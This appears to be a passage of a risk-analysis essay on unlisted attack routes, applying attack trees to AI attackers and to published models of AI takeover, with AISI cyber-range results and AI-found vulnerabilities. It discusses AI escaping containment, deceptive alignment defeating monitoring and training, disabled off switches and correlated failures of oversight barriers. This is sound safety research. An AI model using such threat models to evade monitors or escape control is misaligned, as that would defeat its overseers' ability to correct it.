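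### Surprise in place of probability

Risk analysts have known about this difficulty since at least 1981, when Kaplan and Garrick, writing in *Risk Analysis*, imagined a critic who worries only about the scenarios the analyst hasn't thought of. They suggested adding a category for all other scenarios, but acknowledged that assigning it a probability remained a problem. The economist G. L. S. Shackle thought probability was the wrong measure for such a category. Derbyshire (2026), in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*, explains Shackle's alternative and recommends it to risk analysts.

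Shackle asks how surprised you would be if an outcome occurred while you still saw the world as you do now. On a scale from 0 to 10, an outcome gets 0 if nothing seems to prevent it and 10 if it seems impossible. The scores don't have to add up to a fixed total. The analyst can therefore include a "residual hypothesis" for everything unlisted, and when she identifies a new possibility within it, she doesn't have to change the other scores.

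To choose between options, a decision-maker identifies the most striking gain and loss for each, judged by both size and surprise. In Derbyshire's example, an entrepreneur weighs an investment's most striking loss of $10,000, with a surprise score of about 3, against its most striking gain of $25,000, with a score of about 4. She then compares this pair with the pairs for other investments. Some evidence also suggests that asking about surprise widens people's thinking. In an earlier experiment that Derbyshire reports, people named more extreme values when asked for surprising ones than when asked for values that were "extreme, yet still probable".

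For an attack tree, the main advantage is smaller than it seems. Derbyshire objects that under probability a new possibility must take its share from the old ones, which is true of explanations that exclude each other, like the causes in the car experiment. Routes under an OR gate don't exclude each other, so the analyst can add a new one without lowering the probabilities of the rest.

The scores also lose information that a defender needs. If nothing seems to stop a superintelligence from finding an unlisted route, the residual gets a 0, which reflects what the analyst knows. But events with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.6 might both get a 0, and the defender may want to spend very different amounts on preventing them.

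Intervals discard less information. If the analyst can say nothing about P_U, the total for the three-route tree lies anywhere between 0.097 and 1. If she can defend a range for P_U from 0.05 to 0.5, the total lies between about 0.14 and 0.55. That range is narrow enough to decide for an owner who would accept any risk below 0.6, or for one who would accept nothing above 0.1. An owner whose limit is 0.3 still has to choose which part of the range to act on.

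### The weight a decision implies

That owner can't avoid the question by declining to give a number. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on how the public should assess risks from AI, compares those risks with the risk to the space shuttle Challenger and argues that rough, contested probabilities are unavoidable whenever people have to choose and "doing nothing" is one of the options.

Suppose a successful break-in would cost a company $50 million. For $1 million, it could install general monitoring that halves the chance of success through unlisted routes but does not affect the listed ones. In the three-route tree, this lowers the total risk by 0.903 × P_U / 2, which saves about $22.6 million × P_U on average. The monitoring is worth its price if P_U is above about 0.044. A company that judges by average costs and declines to buy it is acting as if P_U were lower than that, even if its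 risk report leaves the residual blank.

A follower of Shackle could answer, perhaps correctly, that the company never used a probability and simply found the certain cost more striking than the possible loss. Choices reveal a definite probability only if they are consistent with one another in the ways that Karni and Vierø's axioms require, and real choices often aren't. Even then, a single decision shows only whether the company's implied probability was above or below 0.044. But the company still has to buy the monitoring or go without it, and it can check whether it would defend the value its choice implies. A residual set by judgment needs the same defense, because otherwise the analyst could assign a sizeable probability to almost any disaster.

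The choice may not require an exact value of P_U, because the unknown part often differs between the options. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) models a person who knows that her beliefs may be incomplete. She gives each action a its own weight ξ(a) for unknown outcomes and assigns those outcomes a value v*:

value of a = ξ(a) × v* + (1 − ξ(a)) × expected value from known outcomes.

Suppose a familiar system has an expected value of 10 over the outcomes we know about, a new system has 12, and an unknown outcome has a value of −100 for either. If we give unknown outcomes a weight of 0.01 for the familiar system, its overall value is 8.9. The new system is better only if its own weight for unknown outcomes is below about 0.028. Someone choosing between them therefore has to judge whether the new system is more than about 2.8 times as likely as the familiar one to bring an outcome she hasn't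 thought of.

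## How a more capable attacker enlarges the missing part

An analyst who has set a residual probability for today's attackers will need to raise it as attackers improve. The size of the increase depends mainly on how many routes the people who drew the tree could not have found. A simple model illustrates this with hypothetical numbers.

### A model of routes that are hard to find

Suppose a system has many routes to the attacker's goal, some much harder to find than others. Analysts list most of the easy ones and few of the hard ones. A more capable attacker can find harder ones. Call an unlisted route usable if the attacker can both find it and make it work, and let m be the expected number of usable unlisted routes. If each route exists independently of the others and none is likely on its own, the chance that there are none at all is exp(−m). The attacker needs only one, so

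P_U = 1 − exp(−m).

Let m be 0.05 for an attacker about as capable as the analyst. The attacker then improves in five steps. In one version of the system, m doubles at every step. In the other, the system has a finite number of routes and m can't rise above 0.2.

| Steps above human level | m, doubling | P_U | m, capped | P_U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
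| 2 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 0.2 | 0.18 |

The two versions are identical for the first two steps, and human experience covers only the top row. Even an analyst with perfect records of every attacker up to the second step couldn't tell whether the fifth step leads to 0.80 or 0.18.

For m to keep doubling, each step must bring as many new routes within reach as all the earlier steps together, so hard routes must greatly outnumber easy ones. This is plausible in a system where routes combine several parts, because the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of parts in each. Twenty parts make 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and 4,845 groups of four. But most combinations are useless to an attacker, and a simple system such as a steel box probably has a limited number of routes, so m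 may stop doubling early.

An analyst who can't choose between the versions should average their values of P_U, weighted by how likely she thinks each version is. If she gives the doubling version only one chance in four, P_U at the fifth step is about 0.34, nearly twice its value in the capped version.

The formula also assumes that routes don't come in clusters. Suppose a system has an even chance of containing a family of related flaws that provides 3.2 usable routes on average, and otherwise has no usable routes. Then m is still 1.6, but P_U is only about 0.48, because half of such systems have no routes to find.

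A larger P_U also does not always mean that the missing routes make up a larger share of the risk. If the combined probability of success through the listed routes stays at 0.097, as in the three-route tree, a P_U of 0.80 gives a total of 0.82 and a completeness factor of about 0.12. But a stronger attacker will be better at the listed routes too. If their combined probability rises to 0.6, the total is 0.92 and the completeness factor is 0.65.

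It is hard to say what a capability step corresponds to in practice. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks leading models can complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Five doublings at that pace would take about two years. Newer models have beaten that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. But task length measures how long a person would need for the work, and nobody has shown that m doubles whenever task length does.

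### A network with no planted route

AISI has also run the closest thing to a direct test of the model, using cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practicing attacks. In its earlier ranges, experts arranged the machines and their weaknesses into what AISI calls "sequential attack chains", so the designers laid out the route themselves. One of these ranges, The Last Ones, is a small company network with weak defenses and a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a person 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model completed 16.

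The designers who built the route through the range The Last Ones could have drawn its attack tree in full. A model that completes the range has shown that it can carry out a long route the designers already knew, but it may never have needed to find one they missed.

Zero Energy, the range AISI reported on in December 2026, is different. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a network that had been through threat modeling and a security design review, with "no intentionally planted route to compromise". Threat modeling means working out how someone might attack a system, which is what attack trees are for. AISI built the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defense agency, helped review the design. The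 work took five months. AISI told the models only to gain administrative control of the company's research systems.

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that they had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

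The twelve successes are good evidence about this network. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on it were below about 0.78, twelve in a row would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. The successes are much weaker evidence about networks in general, because every run attacked the same one. Even if only one carefully designed network in twenty had a route that its designers missed, a test of a single network would have a 5% chance of finding such a route.

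A defender who had tested the network only with GPT-5.6 Sol would have seen nothing but failed attacks, and she couldn't have predicted from them that a newer model would get in nearly every time. The Good-Turing estimate can't predict such a change either. For this network, the chance of a break-in went from roughly zero to nearly one between two models from the same company, so the smooth rise in the table could describe only an average over many systems.

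### What the Zero Energy result leaves out

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the limits AISI gives, several of which made the attack easier. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results don't describe what a member of the public could get the models to do. The network ran automated protection software but had no people or AI systems to respond to an intrusion. AISI also turned off one group of Windows protections, which didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onward.

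Other limits may have made the test harder. A larger network, real users to deceive, and the old, half-forgotten equipment found in most companies' systems would each have added possible routes. AISI thinks that a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could also have improved the models' results. It is hard to say whether the limits made the test easier or harder overall, but the lack of anyone to respond is probably the most serious, because a good security team would have a long time to notice something during a 15-hour run.

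A misconfiguration also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing ones, which AISI had not intended. Because they could skip that stage of the attack, the result is weaker evidence of their skill.

The misconfiguration arguably makes the case stronger evidence about unmodeled branches, though. Experts had spent five months designing, building and securing a network, and it still contained an opening that none of them intended. A review of the design could easily miss this kind of mistake, because it was in the network as built. Pinchinat and colleagues' formal check could miss it for the same reason.

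AISI could learn more about how many routes exist by repairing whatever each successful run relied on and then repeating the test. If the models stopped getting in after two repairs, that would suggest that attackers of their ability have few routes. If they still got in after twenty, the doubling version would look more realistic, at least for networks like this one.

OpenAI already treats the ability to find such routes as a separate danger level. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model can reach the "Critical" cyber threshold by devising and carrying out "end-to-end novel strategies" against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. AISI thinks the Zero Energy results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the threshold.

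### Flaws in real software

Zero Energy was still a simulation that its testers built. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on ordinary software and hardware in current use. Each challenge in its FrontierCyber tests sets a verifiable security goal, and the testers plant no flaw and prepare no route to the goal. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

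If we assume every challenge has the same m, the formula gives values of about 0.48 and 0.16 for those success rates, so m roughly tripled between the two models, which is more than the doubling in the table. The comparison is rough because some challenges involve flaws that were already public and the challenges aren't all alike.

Irregular also grouped the challenges by how hard it expected them to be:

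| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the first three levels, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Some of this may be chance, but these results are a problem for the simple model, which puts all routes on a single scale of difficulty. If a route that looks hard to people can be fairly easy for an AI, an AI that is no better than people overall may still find routes that no person would list.

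Neither model solved an Elite challenge, and Irregular found no successful attacks against fully hardened targets. These results are the best evidence in these tests that strong defenses still work. They fit the capped version of the model, in which the hardest targets have no usable routes left, but they also fit the doubling version, in which the routes exist and these two models can't reach them. Before the Astra models, Zero Energy would also have seemed to have no usable routes.

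GPT-6 Astra also found several zero-days, flaws unknown to the product's maker. One was in a widely used open-source database. Irregular reproduced it in several release lines, including the latest, so it had gone unfixed through more than one round of development in code that anyone could inspect.

Heavily reviewed code has turned out to contain many other flaws. Programmers around the world have studied the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, for decades. Yet its developers patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month this autumn, according to a speech by NCSC chief executive Richard Horne (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Horne said that AI was making it possible to find and fix flaws faster than ever. Geller (2026) reports in *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities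 more quickly and cheaply than humans could* that AI has also found widespread flaws in the embedded software that critical infrastructure depends on, more quickly and cheaply than people could.

Years of review remove the flaws that reviewers can find but reveal much less about the rest. For large programs, this is fairly strong evidence against a low limit on the number of flaws.

A flaw is often only one step in an attack. GPT-6 Astra found a flaw in a common web browser and used it to run its own code inside the program. Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, which normally contains such code, so a complete attack would also have needed a way through the sandbox. An attack tree puts these two steps under an AND gate. If a stronger attacker's chance of having a usable flaw rises from 0.1 to 0.5 for each barrier, and the barriers are independent, its chance of passing both rises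 from 0.01 to 0.25. Layers keep the probability of a complete attack low for weak attackers, but as attackers improve, that probability can grow by a larger factor than the chance of passing any one layer.

### A leaf with a price near zero

An attacker can also surprise the analyst on a leaf that is already in the tree. Many analysts would include "break the encryption" but give it a probability close to zero, because generations of mathematicians have tried and failed to break the standard methods.

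Suppose an AI then finds a new attack on one of these methods that runs in quasi-polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows far more slowly than exponentially with the problem's size, but faster than any fixed power of it. For a problem of size 1,000, a typical exponential formula, 2ⁿ, gives about 10³⁰¹ steps, while a typical quasi-polynomial one, n raised to the power log₂ n, gives about 10³⁰. Even at a billion billion steps a second, 10³⁰ steps would take tens of thousands of years, so a huge theoretical advance can still leave an attack impractical.

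An analyst who had given this leaf a probability near zero would still be right for now. But her reason would be weaker than she thought, because the failures of human mathematicians are evidence about what people can find. For a more capable attacker, she should at least ask how much of her confidence comes from those failures and how much from a proof.

A proof that a class of attacks can't work removes those routes for every attacker, however capable, as long as the proof's assumptions hold in the real system. A better search for attacks lowers m only for attackers who search in a similar way. Proof is one of the few things that can justify a cap, and AI is getting better at producing proofs too.

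### What real attackers did in 2026

The records for 2026 give only limited evidence that attackers are using many new hidden routes, though we might expect them to be by now if AI made such routes easy to find.

*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that one public tracker counted 97,664 new software vulnerabilities in 2026 by November 14, more than twice the 48,150 counted in all of 2025. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the new ones to AI-assisted searching. Yet the share that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the share in July was similar for flaws that AI had discovered, at about 1%.

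If the exploited share was 1.4% in both years, the number of exploited flaws still roughly doubled, from about 670 to about 1,370. Google uses a much narrower count and found a smaller rise. Greig (2026), in *Google*, a news report on the company's threat data, gives 141 exploited flaws for January to August, against 127 in all of 2025. At that pace, the yearly figure would rise by about two-thirds. Google's researchers say the rise comes from attackers quickly turning high-risk flaws into working attacks, rather than from "a flood of new zero-days".

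These statistics also mostly cover publicly reported flaws, which an analyst can add to her tree. If an intruder uses an unreported flaw and leaves no trace, that flaw appears in neither the total nor the exploited share, so we can't use the 1.4% to estimate how many unlisted routes exist.

The NCSC's findings are harder to dismiss. In November it described "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, but added that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of what it had seen. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes Horne as saying that the threat is growing "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". The agents add speed, low cost and exhaustive searching.

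This is good evidence about current attackers, and a company planning for next year should take it seriously. It is weaker evidence about how many hard routes exist, for two reasons. Many of these attackers use cheap open models or illegally resold access, so their systems are probably less capable than the ones AISI tested. Attackers also have no reason to look for a hidden route while an obvious one is open. As with Schneier's safe, a defender finds out what the next easiest route is only by making the easiest one harder.

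Strong models seem to behave the same way. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, in most cases by basic means. At least some of these developers' models could find new flaws, but they usually didn't need to.

The missing routes therefore matter most where the defenses are good. Suppose a careless company's listed routes have a combined probability of 0.6 and its unlisted ones 0.2, giving a total of 0.68 and a completeness factor of 0.88. If fixing the obvious problems cuts the listed part to 0.05, the total falls to 0.24, but the completeness factor falls to about 0.21. The company is much safer, and its attack tree now describes only a small part of the remaining risk. The NCSC's advice to get the basics right and the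 warning from Zero Energy can both be correct, because most organizations resemble the company before the fixes, while Zero Energy resembles it afterward.

### Defenders with the same tools

The simple model leaves out a defender who can search as effectively as the attacker. A company can run the same AI on its own network, find the unlisted routes first and close them. Two searches with the same blind spots make a capture-recapture estimate unreliable, but the similarity helps here because the defender wants to find the routes the attacker would find. GPT-6.2 Astra got into Zero Energy every time, so one run before an attack would have shown AISI at least one working route. A defender would still need to search again after each repair because different runs may use different routes.

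How much this helps depends on the share of routes that defenders close. If they close half at every capability step, m after five doublings is 0.8 instead of 1.6, and P_U is still 0.55. To keep m at its original 0.05, they would have to close 31 of every 32 routes, or about 97%. That may be possible for a small network whose owner can test it every night, but it would be much harder for a hospital with thousands of devices that it can't easily update.

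Defenders also have to finish repairing a flaw before anyone else uses it. Greig describes an AI research agent that found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's software. The flaw became public in February, and within four days Google saw a group of attackers exploiting it. Five more groups followed within a week. The discovery let careful customers apply the fix, but it also gave attackers a route they may not have found themselves.

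Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and that AI-enabled attacks will probably grow while automated defense catches up. That imbalance might be temporary. A superhuman attacker would create a different problem, because the defender would need a system of similar ability to search for attack routes. If the attacker is the most capable AI in existence, the defender can use either weaker systems, which may miss the same routes that people miss, or a copy of the attacker, which she has no good reason to trust.

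### From software to everything else

Nearly all of this evidence comes from software, where it is unusually easy to search for attacks. An attacker can often practice on a copy of the target, loses almost nothing when an attempt fails, and usually learns within seconds whether it worked. In The Last Ones, a model lost nothing even when it set off an alarm. Outside software, a failed attempt to bribe an official warns the official, and a laboratory experiment can take weeks however clever its designer is. Greater intelligence may therefore add fewer usable routes through the physical and social world than through software, particularly routes that depend on trial and error.

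People have searched software for weaknesses more thoroughly than most other things. Companies pay specialists to attack their programs, and fuzzers run millions of tests overnight. Few people have searched as systematically for every way to mislead a power company's staff or take control of a supply chain. Human institutions may therefore contain many unlisted routes that aren't very hard to find, and institutions can't issue a patch when someone discovers one.

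The cyber tests don't settle which consideration is stronger. Zero Energy had no real users, so no attack there could work by deceiving an employee. AISI's Cooling Tower range simulates an attack on industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed to complete it, but the model got stuck in the ordinary office network, before it reached the part that would have tested its ability with industrial systems. Geller's embedded flaws are the closest link between cyber and physical attacks, because such software controls physical machinery, but finding a flaw in a controller is still far from causing a particular physical result.

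The software results give a reason, in any field, to distrust the argument that a route can't exist because capable people looked for it and found nothing. That argument would have failed for Zero Energy and for the database flaw. But the results don't supply a value of m for other fields, and an analyst who applies the software figure to them is guessing.

The structure of the tree also limits what she can carry over. If a goal requires both a hidden route through software, with a probability of 0.8, and a physical step, with a probability of 0.1, the combined probability is 0.08. Further tests on cyber ranges could move the first number closer to 1, but that would raise the combined probability to at most 0.1. Almost all of the remaining doubt is about the physical step, which those tests don't measure.

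## How published trees of AI takeover treat missing branches

Cyber tests cover only part of a takeover. A tree for the whole event also needs branches for physical steps, politics and the decisions of the people who build the AI. Researchers have published several such models. One from 2017 contains no numbers but includes branches labeled "other". Another, from 2026, gives precise numbers but has no branch for anything unlisted.

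### Catch-all branches without numbers

Barrett and Baum (2017), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, built a fault tree called ASI-PATH. At its root, a superintelligence causes a global catastrophe. This happens only if six conditions all hold:

1. An AI can become superintelligent by repeatedly improving itself.
2. People build a "seed AI" capable of starting that process.
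3. Containment fails.
4. People's attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
5. The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely.

The first three conditions together give the AI enough advantage to dominate the world, which is close to takeover in the sense used here. The other three concern what it does with that advantage.

Several of the lower layers have catch-alls. The possible routes to a seed AI are designing something new, copying a human brain in software, and a branch called "other seed AI". Another catch-all covers new designs that don't fit the named types, and a third covers other reasons why an attempt to make the AI's goals safe might fail.

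One catch-all branch could raise or lower the risk. It covers unlisted safety measures that developers might build into the seed AI. The gate above it is marked "AND/OR?" because Barrett and Baum don't know whether one successful measure would be enough or all of them are necessary. Suppose three listed measures each fail with a probability of 0.5. If one success is enough, safety fails with a probability of 0.125, and a fourth equally reliable measure lowers this to about 0.06. If all the measures are necessary, the fourth raises the probability of failure from 0.875 to about 0.94. An analyst would need to know which gate applies to interpret a probability assigned to this branch.

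The containment part has no catch-all. Containment can fail because the limits on the AI's self-improvement break down or because nothing holds the finished superintelligence. (Barrett and Baum first join these two failures with "or" and in the next sentence with "and". If each had a probability of 0.5, the probability that containment fails would be 0.75 with "or" and 0.25 with "and".) The gap is less serious than it looks because "ASI escapes superintelligence containment" is a single undivided leaf. It covers every method of escape, including ones that the designers of the containment didn't anticipate, although the car experiment suggests that an expert would assign too little probability to those.

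The tree also has no steps between escaping and dominating the world, so in it the AI has its decisive advantage as soon as containment fails. Any physical or political obstacles in between are missing requirements, and leaving them out makes the risk look too high.

The top layers have no catch-all either. Because all six conditions are necessary, a missing branch below one of them can raise the total probability only by a limited amount. If each condition had a probability of 0.7, the total would be about 0.12. A forgotten way for containment to fail could raise that condition to 1 at most, and the total to about 0.17. A route that bypasses one of the conditions has no such limit. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a possible example, in which people hand over more and more authority until they have no realistic way to take it back. That scenario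 doesn't require a self-improving AI. Barrett and Baum chose to model only self-improving AI, so their tree can't give the total risk of takeover.

They assigned no probabilities because many of the values are highly uncertain and rigorous estimates would have taken much more research. They hoped someone would make those estimates later.

### A median of 12.8%

*Monte Carlo Probabilistic Assessment of Loss of Human Control Over Advanced AI*, a preprint posted in June 2026, assigns probabilities. It uses a bowtie diagram, which has an unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, with barriers along the lines between them. Here, that event is a loss of human control over advanced AI by 2070.

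Each of the six threats on the left has a base probability and two or three barriers that might stop it. The base probability multiplied by the barriers' failure probabilities gives the threat's contribution to the total. These are the central values, with the contributions worked out from them:

| Threat | Base probability | Barrier failure probabilities | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | 0.15 | 0.60, 0.40, 0.45 | 0.016 |
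| Power-seeking | 0.18 | 0.50, 0.55, 0.40 | 0.020 |
| Deceptive alignment | 0.20 | 0.60, 0.50, 0.45 | 0.027 |
| Irreversible lock-in of bad values | 0.12 | 0.55, 0.50, 0.45 | 0.015 |
| Disabled off switches | 0.14 | 0.65, 0.60, 0.40 | 0.022 |
| Malicious use | 0.10 | 0.45, 0.55 | 0.025 |

Deceptive alignment means an AI behaves well only until it can safely pursue other goals. The three barriers against it are training the AI to accept correction, monitoring its internal workings, and using alignment techniques that still work on more capable systems.

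The contributions add up to about 12.4%. A simulation with 1,000 draws from ranges around these values gives a median of 12.8%, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%.

That interval is very narrow for an event that has never happened. It is narrow partly because the simulation draws each input separately, so high draws for some inputs offset low draws for others. The total would be about 30% with every input at the top of its range and about 4% with every input at the bottom. In the preprint's sensitivity test, moving only the six base probabilities up or down together gave totals from 8.2% to 17.9%. Experts who are too hopeful about one safeguard may well be too hopeful about the others, in which case their errors wouldn't cancel.

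The calculation also treats the barriers as independent. An AI that can fool a monitoring system can probably also fake its way through training, so the barriers against deception could easily fail together. In the extreme case, where all of a threat's barriers fail whenever its most reliable one does, the same threats and input values would give a total of about 38%. The preprint acknowledges that correlated failures could make its estimate too low. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), based on a workshop with 22 experts, says that most current models assume independence and that this is rarely justified, because an AI that is good at one step of an attack tends to be good at the others.

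The interval also doesn't account for missing branches. It reflects uncertainty about 23 input values, but it is calculated as if the six threats in the table were the only ones. The table has no row for "other" threats, and it omits the slow handover of authority, for example.

### Adding a residual branch

We can see how much this matters by adding a residual branch to the result. With the illustrative completeness factor of 0.3 from Everett and Dezfuli's example, the total is 0.128 / 0.3, or about 43%. The residual probability is

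P_U = (0.427 − 0.128) / (1 − 0.128) ≈ 0.34.

We could also borrow the ratios of total to known risk from the history of spaceflight, which ran from about 3 to about 10 for most early systems. Multiplying 12.8% by 10 gives 128%, which is impossible, so we first have to convert the probability to a rate:

−ln(1 − 0.128) ≈ 0.137.

This reverses the formula from the previous section, P = 1 − exp(−m). The rate m can exceed 1, unlike a probability, so we can multiply it by the ratio and then convert the result back to a probability.

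| Ratio | Rate | Total probability | Residual probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.41 | 34% | 24% |
| 5 | 0.68 | 50% | 42% |
| 10 | 1.37 | 75% | 71% |

None of these totals is an estimate of the danger from AI. The spaceflight ratios come from accidents, not attacks, and they include causes that were known but underestimated. There is no reason to expect a list of AI threats to be as incomplete as an early risk model of the Shuttle.

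For this model, the ratios may well be too high. "Power-seeking" is a broad category that covers many routes nobody has listed, whereas a rocket's fault tree lists individual parts and failures. The preprint also inferred its 18% for power-seeking from a survey in which the median expert gave a 5% chance of extinction. Those experts could take unlisted routes into account, so adding a residual branch would count some of the risk twice. Because some of the preprint's inputs come from experts' views of the overall danger, its agreement with expert surveys is weak evidence that it is right. But a superintelligence would look for routes outside the list, which could make the true ratio higher than any in the spaceflight record.

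The exercise does show that the reported interval leaves out an uncertainty that could be much larger than those it includes. Changing the completeness factor from 0.2 to 0.4 lowers the total from 64% to 32%, a range about ten times as wide as the interval. With the listed threats at 12.8%, the total stays below the interval's upper end of 14.4% only if the residual probability is below about 2%, which requires a completeness factor of at least 0.89. The preprint describes itself as the first publicly available assessment of its kind, and I don't see how a first attempt could justify so much confidence in its list.

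### Listing the ways to survive

Another approach is to list the ways humanity could survive. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, name four:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** powerful AI systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying us.
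- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

AI destroys humanity only if all four fail, so the failures sit under an AND gate. Each story's probability is conditional on the earlier stories having failed, so the calculation doesn't require them to be independent. A moderate optimist who gives each story a 0.5 chance gets a 6.25% risk of destruction. Someone who has more faith in alignment might give the four stories 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, which leads to

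0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.216.

Here a missing branch makes the danger look too high. If there were a fifth way to survive, with a 0.3 chance of working when the other four had failed, the 0.216 would fall to about 0.15. Leaving out that branch is the same error as forgetting a step that an attacker must complete.

Cappelen and colleagues also consider whether people might upload their minds and merge with AI, rival AIs might hold each other in check forever, or God or aliens might intervene. They treat these possibilities as special cases of alignment or oversight. They say readers could add an option for "other survival stories", but doubt that it would justify a strong optimist's risk estimate of 1 in 10,000. The arithmetic supports that doubt, because to lower the risk from 0.216 to that level, the unlisted stories would have to save humanity in 99.95% of the cases where the listed ones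 failed. The missing stories could still matter a lot in less extreme disagreements, since an extra story with an even chance of working would halve any of these estimates.

This approach doesn't require a list of ways that AI could destroy humanity, and Cappelen and colleagues deliberately don't give one. Unlisted attack routes still affect the estimate, because they lower the chance that oversight works. If the moderate optimist arrived at 0.5 for oversight by imagining only familiar attacks, and the right figure was 0.2, the risk would be 10% instead of 6.25%. Missing ways to survive have the opposite effect and make the estimate too high.

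The bowtie calculation's list of threats gives 0.128 and Cappelen and colleagues' list of survival stories gives 0.216, but these figures describe different events, so they can't serve as lower and upper limits on the same risk. If they could, the residual probability would be at most about 0.10. The bowtie calculation stops at 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues look a few thousand years ahead. Cappelen and colleagues also don't count it as destruction if AI holds political power but leaves people largely free in their private lives, which would be a takeover by the definition used here. Even with matching definitions, the upper limit would depend on someone's estimate for oversight, and that estimate has to allow for attacks nobody has thought of.

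### Residual terms in models of AI misuse

Much of the recent quantitative work is about people who misuse AI, particularly for cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates the yearly damage from nine types of attack, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It has no category for other attacks. Its method comes from *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, which sets the leak term to zero.

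They considered attack trees but rejected them because a tree would have to describe one specific network, which might not represent the others, and would need more expert estimates than anyone could collect. They instead use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog that sorts attackers' behavior into 14 tactics, such as gaining access or stealing passwords. In their models, an attack succeeds only if every included tactic succeeds.

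For the most skilled attackers, the models often leave a tactic undivided, because the methods are "often unknown or highly varied". ASI-PATH likewise treats escape as an undivided leaf. The models therefore make some allowance for missing methods within a step, but none for missing types of attack.

The way Murray and colleagues chose the nine types makes this second gap more important. Combining the available categories of attacker, target and attack can give 560 possibilities, according to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. To narrow such a list down, they favored attacks that were common in the past and removed ones they considered unrealistic, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. That is reasonable for a world without AI, but AI might make such an attack realistic, and the model would then leave out the change it was built to measure. They partly guard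 against this by pairing similar attacks on smaller and larger targets, to see whether AI lets the same group attack better-defended victims.

In seven of the nine types, the AI systems of the time raised the estimated damage. A missing tenth type doesn't affect that finding, but it would make the sum of the nine an incomplete estimate of the total cyber risk from AI. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

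*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* also describes a small test of expert review. The researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a model, and the reasons given for them, then sent the model to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This is encouraging evidence that a reviewer can spot a wrong probability, but the researchers did not delete any steps, so the test doesn't show whether a reviewer would notice a missing one.

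Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that any model covers only some of the possible scenarios, so many current methods may in effect give lower limits on the risk. Such limits can still help people compare safeguards, but they are poorly suited to showing that a system is safe enough, which requires an upper limit. Nobody has an objective test for when a set of scenarios is sufficient. The problem is worst for loss of control, which has no historical cases and no equivalent of the MITRE catalog.

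The 12.8% is a lower limit only if the estimates for the listed scenarios aren't too high. Unpacking and forgotten requirements could make the 12.8% too high even though its list of threats is incomplete.

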